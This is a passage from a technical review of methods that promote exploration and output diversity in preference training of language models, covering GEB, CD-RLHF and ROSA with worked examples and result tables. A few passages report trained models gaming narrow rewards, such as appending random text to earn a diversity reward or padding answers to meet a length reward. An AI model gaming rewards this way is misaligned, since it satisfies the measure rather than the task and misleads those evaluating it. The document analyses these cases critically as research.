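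This extra pull towards the reference policy is a failure of optimism, but it could preserve some variety, because preference training often narrows a model's outputs compared with the reference. It would not help the policy find good answers that the reference rarely gives.

### The corrected bonus

Li and colleagues propose a test for whether a bonus is optimistic. Take the rate at which the bonus grows when the policy gives a response more often. This rate should be lower for responses that training has already sampled often:

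∂/∂π_s(y|x) [∂L_bonus/∂π(y|x)] < 0

Here π_s is the combined sampling policy of all rounds so far. It can't be calculated, so the reference policy replaces it. Rarity under the reference policy thus serves as a proxy for uncertainty, whereas ensemble methods estimate uncertainty from disagreement among the ensemble's members. As the haiku example showed, an answer can be rare even when the preference data make its quality clear.

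The paper's correction, the General Exploratory Bonus (GEB), replaces the ratio π/π_ref inside h with a freely chosen positive function u. If u depends only on π, it must fall as π rises, apart from a technical lower limit. Under reverse KL, the bonus is then proportional to the average of u over the reference policy's responses. The experiments use three versions which, after dropping constants, are −π, 1/π and arctanh(1 − π). The last rises steeply as π approaches zero.

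Li and colleagues concede that the practical versions of the earlier methods SELM, XPO and VPO have worked, thanks to various adaptations and approximations. They also concede that all three fit their framework, with u = 1 − log π for SELM and XPO. But they object that the original justification fails and that the adaptations don't carry over to other measures of distance.

Meeting the condition does not guarantee that probability moves towards rare responses, however. The condition looks at one response at a time, while the probabilities must sum to one, so what counts is how the push on one response compares with the push on another. Take the two responses with shares of 90% and 10% again, and start with the policy equal to the reference policy. The push on a response is the change in the bonus per unit of extra probability:

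| Bonus | Push on the common response | Push on the rare response | Probability moves towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| −π | −0.90 | −0.10 | the rare one |
| −log π (SELM and XPO) | −1.00 | −1.00 | neither |
| 1/π | −1.11 | −10.00 | the common one |
| arctanh(1 − π) | −0.91 | −0.53 | the rare one |

All four satisfy the condition, but at this starting point the 1/π bonus moves probability away from the rare response, because the bonus grows very large when any response becomes nearly impossible. The SELM and XPO bonus has no average effect until the comparisons have moved the policy. After that, it tends to push the policy further from the reference in the same direction.

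In practice, Li and colleagues apply the bonus only to rejected responses, as several earlier methods did, to avoid making preferred responses less likely. The probability taken from rejected responses can then go to any other response. They say that rejected responses lie in low-probability regions, so the restriction keeps the optimism intact. This reasoning is hard to follow, since every version of the bonus rewards the policy for making the responses it covers less likely. If rejected responses were the rare ones, the bonus would discourage the rare responses it is meant to encourage. The restriction did raise the −π version's win rate on Mistral from 79.78% to 81.00%. But part of that gain may come from discouraging rejected responses more strongly than DPO does, which has little to do with exploration.

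### What the experiments found

Li and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds each, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. The win rates below show how often each trained model beat its starting model on test prompts. The pass@16 figures come from a separate mathematics experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. All results use reverse KL.

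| Training | Win rate, Mistral | Win rate, Llama | Distinct 2-grams | Distinct 3-grams | Distinct 4-grams | Average pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.42% | 73.11% | 0.2700 | 0.6349 | 0.8418 | 56.94% |
| GEB, −π | 81.00% | 74.34% | 0.2694 | 0.6323 | 0.8420 | 61.87% |
| GEB, 1/π | 80.00% | 74.76% | 0.2738 | 0.6401 | 0.8448 | 62.75% |
| GEB, arctanh(1 − π) | 79.71% | 74.98% | 0.2730 | 0.6391 | 0.8447 | 62.26% |

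The gain in quality is modest but probably real. In five repeated runs on Mistral, DPO averaged 77.49% and the three GEB versions averaged 79.60–80.60%, each a statistically significant difference from DPO at the 5% level. Across both models and three measures of distance, 13 of the 18 comparisons with DPO were significant at that level, with no correction for the number of tests. GEB also had a tuning advantage, because Li and colleagues used the best of several bonus strengths and DPO has no such setting. The older methods were less consistent. On Mistral, SELM reached 77.56%, VPO 78.57% and XPO 79.71%. On Llama, SELM beat DPO by about a point, while XPO and VPO scored below it.

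#### The evidence on diversity

Li and colleagues conclude that GEB yields "more diverse sampling", partly because the trained policies more often wrote responses that were improbable under the reference policy. This is good evidence that the bonus moved the policy away from the reference, but weak evidence of diversity, since a policy that always gave the same improbable answer would show the same shift.

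The n-gram scores measure variety directly, and the differences are tiny. The largest gain over DPO in distinct 4-grams is 0.003, and the −π version scores slightly below DPO on 2-grams and 3-grams. The repeated runs cover win rates and average rewards but not diversity, so differences this small could be chance. They could also reflect response length, which the paper doesn't report. For comparison, ordinary RLHF roughly halved distinct n-grams in Sun and colleagues' summaries, though the task and the version of the measure were different.

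The scores also mix diversity within each prompt with diversity across prompts, because Li and colleagues calculated them over all the responses sampled in the last round of training, which answer many different prompts. If a policy gave the same answer to a prompt every time, the scores would still mostly reflect differences between prompts. Li and colleagues report no embedding measure to show whether the responses differed in meaning.

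A small effect is not surprising, since results were stable when the bonus was between a hundredth and a millionth of the size of the main loss, and a much stronger bonus made the policy worse. Li and colleagues also checked whether the bonus had produced nonsense by having GPT-4 rate the responses from 0 (fully coherent) to 3 (complete nonsense). Under reverse KL, DPO's responses averaged 1.24 and GEB's averaged between 1.08 and 1.32.

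#### Pass@16 on hard mathematics

The mathematics experiment deliberately chose problems on which exploration should matter. Li and colleagues started with about 17,000 problems and removed some 5,000 that the Qwen model could solve within two attempts. On the remaining 12,000, an automatic checker decided which answers were correct, and each training pair consisted of a correct answer and a wrong one. All three GEB versions beat DPO on every test set:

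| Test set | DPO | GEB, lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 89.80% | 92.80–93.00% |
| OlympiadBench | 57.78% | 64.59–65.78% |
| AIME 2025 | 23.23% | 28.23–29.48% |

These gains are much clearer than the n-gram differences, but pass@16 depends on accuracy as well as variety. A model that solves each problem with a probability of 5.1% per attempt reaches a pass@16 of about 57%, and raising that probability to 6% gives about 63%. An improvement of about one percentage point in single-attempt accuracy could therefore account for the whole average gain, even if the attempts were no more varied. Li and colleagues don't report single-attempt accuracy for this experiment. In the main experiment with the Llama model, GEB raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 67.6% to between 68.4% and 71.0%, so greater accuracy plausibly explains part of the gain. Finding correct answers that the starting model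 rarely gave is still a success for exploration, and it is what the method was designed to do.

In a toy experiment with GEB, a policy chose among 1,000 actions, and the best one was improbable at the start. At each of 5,000 steps, the policy sampled 64 actions, which formed 32 pairs for comparison. With DPO, the policy settled on an inferior action because it never tried the best one. With all three versions of GEB, including 1/π, it found the best action. The bonus therefore improved the final choice, but the policy still gave almost all its probability to one action.

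## Sun and colleagues: a novelty reward that raised measured diversity

Optimistic bonuses are meant to find better answers, and any extra variety in the finished model is a by-product. Sun and colleagues, at the Chinese company Baidu, aimed directly for variety. Their 2025 method, curiosity-driven RLHF (CD-RLHF), rewards the policy for text that a small network predicts badly. In the experiments that supplied the background section's figures for ordinary RLHF, this novelty reward recovered part of the lost diversity, much more in wording than in meaning.

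### How the reward is calculated

Yu and colleagues subtract a prediction error to discourage atypical responses, and CD-RLHF adds one. It also works token by token (a token is a word or word fragment) instead of scoring whole responses:

1. The policy has written part of a response and samples the next token.
2. The frozen reference model processes the text with and without that token. A small encoder turns its last-layer activations into two lists of numbers, one for the text before the token and one for the text after.
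3. A second small network receives the "before" list and the policy's representation of the new token, and predicts the "after" list.
4. If the token was the one the policy considered most probable, the novelty reward is zero. Otherwise it is half the distance between the predicted and the actual list.
5. The novelty reward is normalized, multiplied by a small weight η (0.04 to 0.08) and added to the usual reward, which is the reward model's score minus the KL penalty.
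6. The encoder and predictor keep training on the policy's text, so the error shrinks for text that the policy writes often.

Suppose the policy has written "The best way to learn French is to" and its most probable next token is "practise". If it writes "practise", it gets no novelty reward. If it writes "move", it gets a reward equal to the prediction error, perhaps 3 at first. If the policy then writes "move" in many similar places, the predictor improves and the reward might fall to 1.

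Step 4 also makes the reward depend on the policy's own token probabilities. With a fixed reward and no KL penalty, at least one optimal policy always gives the same answer. Under Step 4, if "move" overtakes "practise" as the most probable token, "move" stops earning the bonus and "practise" starts earning it. If the two are otherwise equally good, training should therefore keep them about equally common. Sun and colleagues don't make this argument, but it follows from the rule.

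The normalization in step 5 is harder to interpret because the description doesn't specify whether the mean covers one response or a whole batch. The formula subtracts the mean novelty reward and divides by the variance. Suppose a response has ten tokens, of which eight were the most probable choice and have a novelty reward of zero, while the other two had errors of 1 and 3. If the mean and variance cover all ten tokens, the eight ordinary tokens get −0.48 each and the others get 0.71 and 3.10. These add up to zero before rounding, as they would for any response. The bonus could then shift credit towards unusual tokens within a response, but it couldn't give one response a larger total than another for being novel overall.

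### Novelty is not doubt about the reward

None of these steps uses the reward model. Suppose a policy almost always answers "Name a river" with "Danube", and all members of a reward ensemble give "Orinoco" the same score as "Danube". The members agree, so a bonus for reward uncertainty is zero, but "Orinoco" still gets a novelty reward because the policy rarely writes it. An unusual answer that every member confidently scores as bad also gets a novelty reward, and the policy avoids that answer only if the lower score outweighs the novelty reward.

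A bonus for reward uncertainty shrinks as developers collect more preferences, whereas a novelty bonus shrinks as the policy repeats itself, even if nobody has judged the text. CD-RLHF keeps the reward model frozen, so if the novelty bonus leads the policy to a response that the reward model overrates, no new feedback corrects the score.

### How much diversity came back

Sun and colleagues trained four open models: Gemma with 2 and 7 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and following general instructions. For each task, they sampled ten completions for each of 2,000 test prompts at a temperature of 1.0 and measured the diversity among each prompt's completions.

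For Gemma-2B on summaries, CD-RLHF raised the distinct n-gram score from 0.2132 under ordinary RLHF to 0.2839, recovering 37% of the drop from the supervised model's 0.4041. It recovered only 18% of the loss in semantic diversity, lowering embedding similarity from 0.7024 to 0.6720, compared with 0.5380 for the supervised model. It also recovered 41% of the loss on the length-corrected n-gram score and 38% on Self-BLEU, so the gain in varied wording is unlikely to have come only from a change in length.

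The table lists each model's results for supervised fine-tuning, ordinary RLHF and CD-RLHF, in that order within each cell. The last column gives the share of the lost semantic diversity that CD-RLHF recovered.

| Task and model | Distinct n-grams | Embedding similarity | Semantic loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Gemma-2B | 0.404 / 0.213 / 0.284 | 0.538 / 0.702 / 0.672 | 18% |
| Summaries, Gemma-7B | 0.358 / 0.118 / 0.136 | 0.544 / 0.760 / 0.748 | 6% |
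| Summaries, Llama-1B | 0.367 / 0.172 / 0.242 | 0.550 / 0.697 / 0.685 | 8% |
| Summaries, Llama-3B | 0.354 / 0.228 / 0.292 | 0.565 / 0.666 / 0.655 | 11% |
| Instructions, Gemma-2B | 0.186 / 0.169 / 0.190 | 0.677 / 0.767 / 0.731 | 40% |
| Instructions, Gemma-7B | 0.215 / 0.235 / 0.265 | 0.638 / 0.730 / 0.686 | 48% |
| Instructions, Llama-1B | 0.206 / 0.168 / 0.183 | 0.652 / 0.781 / 0.760 | 17% |
| Instructions, Llama-3B | 0.197 / 0.181 / 0.222 | 0.689 / 0.768 / 0.735 | 41% |

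CD-RLHF beat ordinary RLHF on both diversity measures in all eight settings. It recovered the smallest share of the lost diversity for Gemma-7B on summaries, 8% for n-grams and 6% for embedding similarity. Ordinary RLHF had reduced diversity the most in that setting. Sun and colleagues trained only Gemma-7B through LoRA adapters, so the model's size may not explain the small recovery. On instructions, three of the four models ended with more distinct n-grams than after supervised fine-tuning, but ordinary RLHF had removed few there. Embedding similarity never returned to the supervised level. The paper reports one number per setting without error ranges, so the consistency across settings is better evidence than any single small difference.

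The weaker semantic gain fits how the reward works, since replacing "couch" with "sofa" can earn it as easily as changing the subject. The gain in average similarity could also come from only a few responses. If ten responses all have a similarity of 0.8 to one another, and one of them changes so that its similarity to the rest is 0.3, the average falls to 0.7. That drop is larger than any improvement over RLHF in the table, but the other nine responses are as similar to one another as before. *Forty Shades of Blue* avoids this problem by rewarding each response for its distance from its closest alternative.

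The novelty reward also did better than most attempts to reward the diversity measures directly. Sun and colleagues reimplemented a method by Hong and colleagues that rewards the policy for low Self-BLEU and low embedding similarity. On summaries, all three models trained with a reward for low embedding similarity ended with higher similarity than under ordinary RLHF. Sun and colleagues don't explain this. Hong and colleagues' method did beat CD-RLHF on distinct n-grams for Gemma-7B summaries, with 0.145 against 0.136.

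#### Which tokens should earn it

With the most probable token excluded, about 20% of tokens received the novelty reward. On summaries with Gemma-2B, rewarding all tokens left diversity about the same and lowered the reward model's score from 0.95 to 0.88. Rewarding only tokens outside the ten most probable gave a distinct n-gram score of 0.261, which keeps about two thirds of the gain over RLHF.

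Raising the KL penalty coefficient β from 0.05 to 0.075 increased diversity and lowered the reward score for both methods. The formula for the best policy predicts both changes, but Kirk and colleagues found the opposite effect on diversity. CD-RLHF outperformed RLHF at both settings.

### Human and GPT-4 comparisons

GPT-4o compared sets of ten completions from the two methods on 50 prompts per task and chose the more diverse set. On summaries, CD-RLHF won 58% of comparisons for Gemma-2B, 46% for Gemma-7B, 58% for Llama-1B and 56% for Llama-3B. On instructions, it won 62% on average. With 50 prompts, the standard error is about seven percentage points, so no single summary result is distinguishable from chance. GPT-4o could also declare a tie, so a 46% win rate doesn't necessarily mean that CD-RLHF lost more often than it won.

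GPT-4o had to give a single answer to two questions, which set was more diverse and which was more related to the prompt, so a win may partly reflect relevance.

Human annotators compared sets of five completions on 25 prompts per task and favoured CD-RLHF for every model. Their instructions defined diversity as variety of structure and paraphrasing. Five summaries that make the same point in different words would score well on that definition, so the human result is better evidence of more diverse wording than of more diverse meaning.

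### Whether quality held up

Sun and colleagues report that quality stayed comparable to ordinary RLHF. The reward model's average score rose in five of the eight settings, stayed the same in one, and fell by at most 0.03 in the other two. But the policies were trained against this same reward model, so if the novelty reward had pushed a policy towards unusual responses that the reward model overrates, those responses would have counted as high-quality.

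GPT-4 provided two partial checks. On MT-Bench, a set of general questions that GPT-4 marks out of ten, CD-RLHF beat RLHF for all four models, by between 0.10 and 0.47 points. This is evidence against widespread exploits, but GPT-4 also scored the responses in the instruction-following preference data, so it may share some of the reward model's preferences. In the other check, GPT-4 preferred CD-RLHF's summaries to RLHF's in 27 of 50 cases, using Llama-3B. Each method's summary was the one with the highest reward-model score of the ten it generated, so the comparison doesn't show how good the other nine were.

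The example outputs suggest that some of the extra variety came from added details and errors. For a post by a 23-year-old who is wondering whether to pay for a master's degree, the five RLHF summaries repeat the same few phrases about financial independence and tuition waivers. CD-RLHF's summaries add details, some of them useful, such as the $40,000 cost and the poster's $23,000 salary. But one says the poster is applying "next fall" and another calls the poster female, neither of which is in the post. The second also contains the garbled word "grearndschools".

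A second prompt asks for a question based on a passage about pollution. The justification in one CD-RLHF answer relies on a false claim that the passage links carbon dioxide emissions to lower demand for steel. All five CD-RLHF answers to this prompt include an explanation, while none of the RLHF answers do, so the policy replaced one uniform format with another.

A few examples can't show how common such errors are, but they fit a known weakness of prediction-error rewards. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as "noise-staring", where the reward is high when the learner observes pure noise. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reproduces the standard case, the noisy TV problem, in a grid of 900 cells. Half the cells show a new random pattern on every visit, so the predictor's error there never falls below a fixed floor, however long it trains. A learner that seeks error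 therefore has a reason to keep going back.

Unlike with the noisy TV, the next state in language generation is fully determined once the policy has chosen a token, so a perfect predictor would have no error. But a two-layer network can't imitate a large language model perfectly, and its error may stay high on garbled or very odd text. During training, the policy sampled only from its fifty most probable tokens, which gave some protection against this.

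### Later criticism and alternatives

No independent replication of CD-RLHF's diversity results appears to have been published by October 2026. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, lists it among five methods that adapt curiosity or related signals to language models, and reports that no existing work compares the five on a shared benchmark. According to the survey, signals computed over a whole response are more semantically meaningful than token-level ones, but it is still an open question whether whole-response signals capture meaningful novelty.

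Rewarding diversity can produce bad outputs when the quality check is narrow. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) trained a model on school maths problems with one reward for correct final answers and another for diversity. The model learned to give the correct answer and then add random text. Multiplying the diversity reward by the similarity between prompt and response didn't fix this, because the model switched to random text that looked related to the prompt. The problem disappeared when a reward model scored the whole response. This favours CD-RLHF's design, which always includes such a score, but the protection depends on how well the reward model judges odd text.

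Where an automatic checker exists, newer methods reward novelty only when the answer is correct. *ExTra* (2026) compares each new response with stored earlier responses to the same prompt and gives no bonus if the new response is incorrect. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) also rewards only correct answers, and measures novelty by how improbable their most surprising tokens are under a frozen copy of the starting model. It objects to measuring novelty against the current policy because the target then drifts during training and the diversity signal weakens. CD-RLHF's target drifts because both the most probable token and the predictor change. Sun and colleagues consider this an advantage, and in their Gemma-2B run on summaries the novelty reward kept improving diversity throughout training.

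Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, object to the extra networks that curiosity needs, which add considerable complexity at the scale of language models. They use the language model's own activations instead. If h is the average activation vector of a response, its bonus is:

bonus = hᵀΣ⁻¹h, with Σ = λ·I + the sum of hhᵀ over the sampled responses to the prompt

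The bonus has the same form as the squared uncertainty of a Bayesian last layer, but the sum runs over responses to the same prompt instead of preference comparisons. Suppose three of four responses have the vector (1, 0), the fourth has (0, 1), and λ is 1. Σ has 4 and 2 on its diagonal, so the three similar responses get a bonus of 0.25 each and the fourth gets 0.5. The bonus therefore directly rewards diversity among responses to the same prompt, whereas CD-RLHF's predictor learns from text written for all prompts.

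Tuyls and colleagues tested the bonus on problems with checkable answers. On a set of competition mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the bonus solved as many problems with 80 attempts per problem as the same model trained without it solved with 256. Ordinary reinforcement learning often lowers pass@k below the starting model's when k is large, and the bonus prevented this. These experiments used no learned reward, so they don't show how the bonus would behave with a reward model that overrates some unusual answers.

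For open-ended writing, *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) comes closer to filling the gap that CD-RLHF left. It trains a classifier to detect whether responses differ in meaning and combines its output with the quality reward, so swapping synonyms should earn much less.

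## GX-Chen and colleagues: treating reward uncertainty as a reason for diverse answers

Sun and colleagues made outputs more varied by adding a novelty term to a single reward. In June 2026, GX-Chen and colleagues, at New York University and Google DeepMind, proposed Randomized Objectives, Set Actions (ROSA), a method that needs no such term. They argue that a policy should give varied answers because nobody knows exactly which reward function is right. ROSA samples several answers to each prompt and credits the best one under each plausible reward function. Pessimistic and optimistic methods instead reduce an ensemble's scores to one number per response.

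### The objective

ROSA starts with a probability distribution ρ over reward functions. For an ensemble, ρ could give every reward model the same weight. The policy writes n answers to a prompt x independently, and the objective is:

maximize over π: E[max_i R(x,Y_i)], with R drawn from ρ and Y₁, …, Y_n drawn from π(·|x)

The calculation takes the highest score among the n answers under each reward function, then averages these scores using the weights in ρ. An answer can therefore be valuable because it is the best under one reward function, even if it scores badly under all the others.

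ROSA requires both separate reward functions and the maximum over the n sampled answers' scores to make a spread of answers optimal. If developers average the reward functions first, each answer gets a single score, and always giving the highest-scoring answer is optimal. This holds even when sampling several answers, because no set of n answers can beat n copies of the best one. If the objective keeps the reward functions separate but uses the mean of the n scores instead of the maximum, it reduces to the averaged reward.

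### Two reward functions, weighted 0.75 and 0.25

Suppose someone asks "What is a crane?" and developers think there is a 75% chance that they mean the bird and a 25% chance that they mean the machine. One reward function gives 1 to an explanation of the bird and 0 to everything else. The other does the same for the machine. The usual ways of combining scores give these results:

| Answer | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
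|---|---|---|---|
| The bird | 0.75 | 0 | 0.32 |
| The machine | 0.25 | 0 | −0.18 |
| Something wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the mean, the best policy always describes the bird. The minimum gives every answer zero, so the policy has nothing to learn from. Subtracting the standard deviation also favours the bird, and it ranks the machine below an answer that is wrong under both reward functions.

For ROSA, let p be the share of answers about the bird, and let all the others be about the machine. The objective is:

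0.75·[1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] + 0.25·[1 − pⁿ]

The first bracket is the chance that at least one of the n answers describes the bird, and the second is the chance that at least one describes the machine. With two samples, the objective is 0.75 at both p = 1 and p = 0.5. Setting its derivative, 1.5·(1 − p) − 0.5·p, to zero gives p = 0.75, where the objective is 0.81. With four samples, the condition becomes 3·(1 − p)³ = p³, which gives p ≈ 0.59.

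GX-Chen and colleagues prove a general formula for reward functions that each give 1 to a different answer and 0 to the rest. If reward function i has weight α_i, the best policy gives its favoured answer with probability:

p_i = 1 − (k − 1)·α_i^(−1/(n−1)) / Σ_j α_j^(−1/(n−1))

The sum covers the k reward functions with the largest weights, where k is the largest number that keeps all the probabilities positive. The other reward functions get no answers at all. For the crane with four samples, the powers are 1.10 and 1.59, so p₁ = 1 − 1.10/2.69 = 0.59. The number of samples has a large effect:

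| Samples n | Bird / machine | Chance that one answer is the one wanted | Chance that at least one of n is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as the mean) | 100% / 0% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 75% / 25% | 62.5% | 81% |
| 4 | 59% / 41% | 55% | 95% |
| 16 | 52% / 48% | 51% | over 99.9% |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe the resulting diversity as calibrated to the uncertainty. In this example, the shares of answers match the probabilities exactly only with two samples. With more samples, the shares move towards equality, because a few answers about the bird are enough to cover that possibility. With more than two reward functions, even two samples don't give proportional shares. If the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the best policy gives the three answers 67%, 33% and 0% of the time with two samples, and 51%, 38% and 11% of the time with four.

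The abstract also claims that ROSA achieves diversity without sacrificing expected reward. That is true when all the reward functions have equal weight, because every favoured answer then has the same average reward. But in the crane example, a user who sees only one answer is worse off with ROSA, and the loss grows with n. ROSA benefits users who can look at several answers and choose.

### How training produces the spread

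Ordinary policy gradient training samples answers and makes each one more likely in proportion to its reward. ROSA replaces the reward with a credit, which is the average over reward functions of:

max_j R(x,Y_j) − max_{j≠i} R(x,Y_j)

This is the amount by which the best score would fall if answer i were missing from the set. For the crane, with four samples:

- Three answers about the bird and one about the machine: the machine answer gets 0.25, and the bird answers get nothing because each has a duplicate.
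- One about the bird, one about the machine and two wrong: the credits are 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0.
- Two about the bird and two about the machine: no answer gets any credit, so the policy doesn't change.

On average, an answer about the bird receives a credit of 0.75·(1 − p)³, which is its weight times the chance that none of the other three samples is about the bird. An answer about the machine receives 0.25·p³. The two are equal when p is about 0.59. If p rises above that, answers about the machine receive more credit on average, and training shifts the policy back toward them.

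Subtracting the best score among the other answers makes the gradient less noisy without changing its average. Without the subtraction, three wrong answers sampled beside one correct answer would all get full credit. *RSPO* (2025), which trains a policy on the best of k answers, calls this problem hitchhiking and links it to slow learning.

The credits become rare when the number of samples, n, is large, because most answers then have a duplicate. For m equally weighted reward functions, GX-Chen and colleagues calculate the objective's curvature at its optimum as n·(n − 1)·(1 − 1/m)^(n−2). With four reward functions, this is 2 for two samples, about 10 for eight and about 0.2 for 32. They therefore suggest using fewer than 2m samples.

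They also test a smoother version, ROSA+Softmax, which replaces the maximum with a weighted average that favours high scores. With four samples, the first correct answer under a reward function adds 0.48 to the objective, the second 0.26, the third 0.16 and the fourth 0.11. Under the maximum, the first adds 1 and the rest add nothing. They prove that, with equal weights, any rule where each further success adds something but less than the one before has the same evenly spread optimum.

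### What one number per answer leaves out

The mean and variance of each answer's reward don't show how the answers' uncertainties are related. Suppose two answers each have a 50% chance of being good. In one situation, exactly one of them is good, and in the other, they are either both good or both bad. Each answer has the same mean and variance in both situations, so its pessimistic or optimistic score is the same too. ROSA's best policy in the first situation splits evenly between the two answers, because two different answers cover both possibilities. In the second, every split does equally well, because variety can't help.

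ROSA also avoids the problem that different zero points cause for worst-case optimization (WCO). Adding 10 to all of one model's scores raises both terms in ROSA's credit by 10, so their difference stays the same. The scale of the scores still matters because a model whose scores are spread twice as widely contributes twice as much credit.

When reward models disagree because people have different tastes, ROSA and WCO have opposite effects. In the earlier example, one reward model scored an assertive answer highest, another scored a warm one highest, and a neutral answer that both scored in the middle had the highest minimum score. With two samples and no KL penalty, ROSA's best policy gives the assertive and warm answers half the time each and never gives the neutral one. That policy is more useful to someone choosing between answers, but a user who gets only one answer has an even chance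 of getting the style they like less.

GX-Chen and colleagues contrast ROSA with bonuses that reward diversity directly. One common bonus multiplies each answer's reward by the share of the other answers that differ from it. A set with four copies of a correct answer then gets a total reward of zero, while a set with two copies and two wrong answers gets 1.33. The bonus can therefore favour a policy that is often wrong over one that is always right.

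Their claim that ROSA ranks policies correctly is only partly true. Replacing wrong answers with correct ones never lowers ROSA's objective, so the objective never favors keeping wrong answers. But it can still rank a policy that is often wrong above one that is always correct. Suppose the bird and the machine are equally likely and both count as correct. With four samples, a policy that always describes the bird scores 0.5, while a policy that describes each 25% of the time and is wrong the other half scores 0.68.

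### Competing preferences

In the first experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a tiny language model from scratch to continue a prompt of three integers with five more. One reward function gave 1 if all five had the same parity (odd or even) as the last integer in the prompt, −1 if all five had the opposite parity, and 0 if they were mixed. The second reward function was the negative of the first.

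The two rewards average to zero for every output, so ordinary policy gradient training learned nothing, and its pass@k curve was identical to the untrained model's. Multiplying the reward by a diversity bonus didn't help, since the product is still zero. Both versions of ROSA learned to give each kind of sequence about half the time, so a user wanting either kind would soon get one by sampling repeatedly.

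The experiment didn't include pessimism, but its effect is easy to calculate. Across the two reward functions, the minimum score is −1 for either kind of consistent sequence and 0 for a mixed one, so maximizing the minimum score would train the model to produce mixed sequences, which neither reward function favours.

This example clearly demonstrates the principle, but it was designed so that averaging the rewards would fail. Real preferences rarely cancel out exactly, and when one answer has even a slightly higher average reward, ordinary training would learn to give that answer.

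### Length preferences on mathematics problems

The second test used Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model already trained to follow instructions, and 7,500 school competition problems from the MATH training set. Four equally weighted reward functions each gave 1 only if the final answer was correct and the response length was within that function's range: up to 400 characters, 400 to 1,600, 1,600 to 4,000, or 4,000 to 40,000. The model wrote eight responses to each problem, and training included a weak KL penalty of 0.001.

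The policy trained with ordinary policy gradient mostly wrote answers of 400 to 1,600 characters. ROSA's policy produced correct answers in all four length ranges, and its overall pass@k was about the same. The researchers measured per-prompt diversity directly by sampling repeatedly on each problem and calculating pass@k separately for each range. However, they measured only diversity in length and report no n-gram or embedding measures.

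Averaging the four reward functions gives every correct response 0.25 whatever its length, so the ordinary policy gained no reward by varying the length of its responses. ROSA made the policy diverse in the way the researchers had specified. This makes it a useful method of control, but the experiment doesn't show that ROSA finds varied solutions when nobody has specified in advance how they should differ.

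The published example also suggests that the extra length can be padding. For the problem "Evaluate (1+2i)6−3i", the short response has 196 characters and the long one has 4,245, just past the threshold for the highest range. GX-Chen and colleagues justify long answers as more didactic, but this one does the same calculation four times, with general remarks about complex numbers in between. The reward functions checked only correctness and length, so padding was an easy way to satisfy the fourth one. A single example doesn't show how common such padding was.

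### Eight judges, some of them wrong

The third test, on uncertainty about which reward is right, is closest to the problem that reward ensembles are meant to solve. GX-Chen and colleagues first used a toy task with a single number as the answer and six reward functions, weighted from 0.1 to 0.3. Ordinary training with a weak entropy bonus settled on the answers favoured by the functions with the largest weights. A strong entropy bonus covered more of the good answers, but also many that no function favoured. ROSA covered each function's favoured answers, in proportion to the weights according to the paper. If the six favoured answers all differ, however, the formula for eight samples predicts flatter shares, with 25% instead of 30% for the largest weight and 12% instead of 10% for the smallest.

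They then returned to Gemma 2 2B and the MATH problems. Each problem had a panel of eight judges, and each judge gave a response 1 if its final answer matched the judge's own target and 0 otherwise. In three versions of the experiment, 6, 3 or 1 of the eight targets were correct, and the training process had no information about which. The researchers compared ROSA with ordinary policy gradient trained on the average score and with two pessimistic rules that follow Coste and colleagues. One rule used the minimum score (WCO), and the other used the mean minus the standard deviation, which is closely related to uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO).

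They report that ROSA was more robust to wrong judges than policy gradient and both pessimistic rules. A policy trained with ROSA also had a higher pass@k than the alternatives on AIME 2025, a much harder mathematics competition, without further training. The paper presents these results in charts, without a table of scores. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so one more solved problem raises pass@k by more than three percentage points.

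#### Why the pessimistic rules had little chance

The test's design explains much of the result for pessimism. Whenever at least one judge is wrong, no response can match all eight targets, so the minimum reward is zero for every response, as in the crane example, and the policy learns nothing.

Subtracting the standard deviation works only if most judges are right. With 6 correct judges, a correct response has a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so it scores 0.32. With 3 correct judges, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so a correct response scores −0.11. A response that matches no target scores zero, so training would discourage correct answers. Learned reward models give graded scores and usually disagree less than these judges, so the result is weak evidence against pessimism in ordinary RLHF.

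#### Why ROSA beat the average

The comparison with policy gradient is harder to explain. If the wrong judges all had different targets, the correct answer would have the highest average score with 6 or 3 correct judges, so the policy that maximizes the average score would always be correct. ROSA's best policy would give the wrong judges' targets in many of its answers. The table shows how often the best policy under each rule would be correct if it could produce every target and there were no KL penalty. ROSA's figures assume eight samples, as in the length experiment.

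| Judges | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation | ROSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 correct, 2 wrong with different targets | 100% | 100% | 44% |
| 3 correct, 5 wrong with different targets | 100% | 0% | 27% |
| 3 correct, 5 wrong with the same target | 0% | 0% | 48% |
| 1 correct, 7 wrong with different targets | An eight-way tie | 0% | 12.5% |

ROSA has a clear advantage only in the third row, where a majority of the judges make the same mistake. Using the average then gives the wrong answer every time, while ROSA still gives the minority's answer about half the time. GX-Chen and colleagues don't explain how they chose the wrong targets, so it is unclear which row is closest to their experiment.

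The wrong targets may also have been answers that Gemma almost never produced. In that case the wrong judges would have given zero to nearly everything, and only the correct judges would have affected training. ROSA would then have amounted to training on the best of several answers with one correct reward function. Its credits shrink as correct answers become common, which could have kept the policy from narrowing and so raised pass@k. If so, the gain came from training on sets of answers, and uncertainty about the reward contributed little. Comparing ROSA with best-of-n training on the average score would help separate the two explanations.

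### Related methods that reward sets of answers

Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying*, use the same objective, which they call ReMax, for simple choices between actions. The idea dates from a 2022 preprint by members of the same group. They want variety for a different reason, to help the learner explore and find the best action.

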